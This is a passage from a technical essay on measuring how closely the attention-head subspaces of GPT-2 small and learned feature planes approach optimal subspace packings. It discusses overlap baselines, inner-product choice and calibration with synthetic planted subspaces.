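Some runs should start at the known optimum, using the coordinates that Conway and colleagues give, with a little noise added. If training returns to the packing and ends with a lower loss than any run from a random start, the other runs missed the packing because of the optimiser. If training leaves the packing and the loss falls, another arrangement has a lower loss. If training stays at the packing but ends with a higher loss than other runs reach, the packing is only a local minimum. Further runs that freeze random planes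 and train only the scale and the threshold would show how much the network gains by moving the planes.

### The attention heads of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. Apart from a constant offset, its output lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the model's 768-dimensional activation space. The weights determine these 144 subspaces exactly.

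For N = 144, k = 64 and d = 768, the lower bound on the mean overlap tr(PᵢPⱼ) is

64 × (9,216 − 768) / (768 × 143) = 4.92

and random subspaces have a mean of 64²/768 = 5.33. A test therefore has to resolve a gap of 8%. Chance variation is no obstacle. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, derived a formula for the variance of the overlap between two random subspaces, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 here. Averaged over all 10,296 pairs, it shrinks to about 0.001.

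Very different arrangements can have a mean overlap of 4.92. Every pair could have that overlap, if such a packing exists. Alternatively, the twelve heads in each layer could be mutually perpendicular, since 12 × 64 = 768. Pairs within a layer would then have zero overlap, and pairs from different layers would average 5.33, the same as random subspaces, however the layers are rotated relative to each other. A histogram of the pairwise overlaps would distinguish the two arrangements.

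The trained model does neither. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared heads by their output subspaces and also by their query, key and value subspaces, which determine what a head reads. Averaged over these four comparisons, the mean overlap is 7.65. The share of the gap closed is

(7.65 − 5.33) / (4.92 − 5.33) ≈ −5.6

so the heads are much more crowded than random subspaces. Because the figure pools four kinds of subspace, it doesn't settle the case for outputs alone. The outputs could still average 4.92 if the other three averaged 8.56. Within layers, the mean overlap is above 7.65 for most layers and kinds of subspace, although for outputs it falls with depth.

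The crowding also shows in the eigenvalues of the sum of all the projection matrices, the counterpart of the matrix F that Ivanov and colleagues analysed. For 144 heads, these eigenvalues average 12, and in a tight fusion frame they would all be 12. A mean overlap of 7.65 implies that their standard deviation is 71% of the average, compared with 28% for random subspaces, so some directions belong to many more heads than others.

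*Flag Varieties* (2026) includes the untrained baseline. Within layers of GPT-2 small, the query subspaces have a mean overlap of 18.8% of the maximum, or 12.0 out of 64. Both random subspaces and a randomly initialised GPT-2 have 8.3%, so the excess comes from training. The larger Llama-3.2-1B has 10.0%, against 3.1% for random subspaces. In both models, the query subspaces in a layer could all be perpendicular, so the best possible value is zero. *Flag Varieties* notes that a few identical heads can produce the same mean as many that partly overlap.

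These results are strong evidence that training doesn't spread heads out, but they don't show that the model is badly arranged. In a packing problem, all overlap counts as interference, but heads may need to share dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that heads with the same known function tend to overlap more. In a two-layer model, heads that copy the previous token pass information to certain later heads by writing into the subspaces those heads read from.

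A head may also use only a few of its 64 dimensions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined five heads in a model with 768 dimensions and found that what each head writes about a token's position is effectively two-dimensional. For one pair of heads, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles between their subspaces was 0.61, compared with 0.004 by chance.

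Weighting the directions by how much the data use them can change the result. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) did this for the attention heads of another model. The subspaces the heads read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and the subspaces they write to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Both effects were very weak.

### Unknown and unequal features

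The number and size of attention heads are known, but a researcher has to estimate the number and dimension of features, and mistakes lower the score even when the packing is perfect. Suppose a model contains ten optimally packed planes and a recovery method finds only six. Their smallest squared distance is 1.111, but six planes alone could reach 1.2, so the model would appear to have closed only 89% of the gap. Misjudging a feature's dimension, which is easy for one like the circle of weekdays, also changes the bound and the baseline.

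For unequal or correlated features, the target has to be the minimum of the loss instead of a tabulated packing. One can find this minimum by estimating how often each feature is active and which features occur together, then minimising the loss numerically for data with those statistics. The result is only as reliable as the loss assumed in the first step of the procedure.

### Which inner product to use

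The angles in a packing depend on the choice of inner product, which a network's behaviour may not determine. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a layer with activations h followed by a linear map W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves every output unchanged because the two changes cancel. But it changes the angles between feature vectors unless D is a rotation or reflection, with or without uniform scaling.

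This freedom can turn a poor packing into an optimal one. A suitable D can place any three different lines in a plane 60 degrees apart, which is the optimal packing. It can also turn any three planes in four dimensions into an optimal packing, if each pair meets only at the origin. In these cases, an optimal result is not evidence about the network until somebody justifies the inner product. With more lines or planes, D can no longer produce every arrangement, but it can still change the score.

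Cain tested the effect on two trained image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, one such D changed the cosine between two activation vectors by 0.13 on average. The predictions stayed the same, but the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after overlapped by only 72% on average. In a convolutional network, the cosines changed by 0.05, and the neighbour overlap was again 72%.

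The planes experiment avoids this problem because its decoder uses the transpose of the encoder. Replacing each Aᵢ with DAᵢ would change the readouts unless D were a rotation or reflection. If the decoder had separate weights, they could cancel any invertible D, and the problem would return.

Transformers lie in between. Many normalise the activation vector by its length before each layer uses it, and a general D would change that length by a different factor for each input. This gives the ordinary inner product some justification. But the normalisation is followed by learned scaling factors, one per coordinate, which researchers can either keep separate or fold into the weights applied next. The choice doesn't affect the model's outputs, but it changes the query, key and value subspaces. TransformerLens, a widely used library, folded the factors in by default in the version that Yamagiwa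 and colleagues used but no longer does, so the same code could give different angles on different versions of the library.

One alternative is whitening, which means choosing D so that activations vary equally in all directions. Cain describes it as one choice among many, not as the true geometry. A careful tester would report the share of the gap under both the ordinary and the whitened inner product, recomputing the random baseline for each, and would accept a verdict only if the two agreed. Leverage scores, ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, are the same for any D because D cancels, as long as the vectors aren't rescaled afterwards.

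### Calibrating with planted subspaces

Errors in recovered subspaces usually make a good packing look more random than it is. Suppose that each estimated subspace keeps a fraction q of the true one, in the sense that tr(P′P)/k = q for the estimate P′, and that the errors are independent and point in random directions. The expected difference between the mean overlap and its random value then shrinks by the factor

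((qd − k)/(d − k))²

For planes in 1,000 dimensions, q = 0.9 reduces the share from 100% to about 81%. In four dimensions, it reduces the share to 64%, because a random error is more likely to point into another feature's plane.

Researchers can get some idea of q by repeating the estimate on resampled data. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) did this for subspaces linked to a language model's behaviours and found them stable. Resampling reveals random error but not errors the method makes every time, such as merging two features that often occur together.

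Planted subspaces can reveal both kinds of error. The researcher generates activations from known subspaces and gives the recovery method only the activations. The test needs at least three arrangements with the same N, k, d and noise: the best known packing, random subspaces and deliberately crowded ones. Comparing the recovered share with the true share for each gives a calibration curve. If the method reports 60% for a perfect packing, then 60% from a real model is compatible with an optimal arrangement. A real model's share of 30% is not evidence of better-than-random packing if the method also reports 30% for random subspaces.

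Huang and Hahn ran a test of this kind on their toy autoencoder with two groups of 20 features. Their method separated the two groups almost perfectly using only the activations. However, it has to divide up the whole space, so it assigned six dimensions to each group instead of five. A packing test that used those estimates would start with the wrong k. Good results on orthogonal groups are also weak evidence that the method works on heavily overlapping ones.

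Researchers can also plant known features through the training data. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by several known factors, then compared the recovered subspaces with the geometry that theory predicts for each factor. The predicted geometries appeared in orthogonal subspaces. The same design would become a packing experiment if it used more factors than can fit orthogonally. The researcher would know the correct features, but training would determine their arrangement.

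For a language model, the closest equivalent is to add artificial features to recorded activations. Each feature needs a known plane and a realistic strength and frequency, and there should be enough features that they overlap. The recovery method then has to find them among the model's own features, whose correlations and uneven frequencies are hard to imitate in synthetic data. Running this test with both packed planes and random planes shows whether the method can distinguish the two under those conditions.
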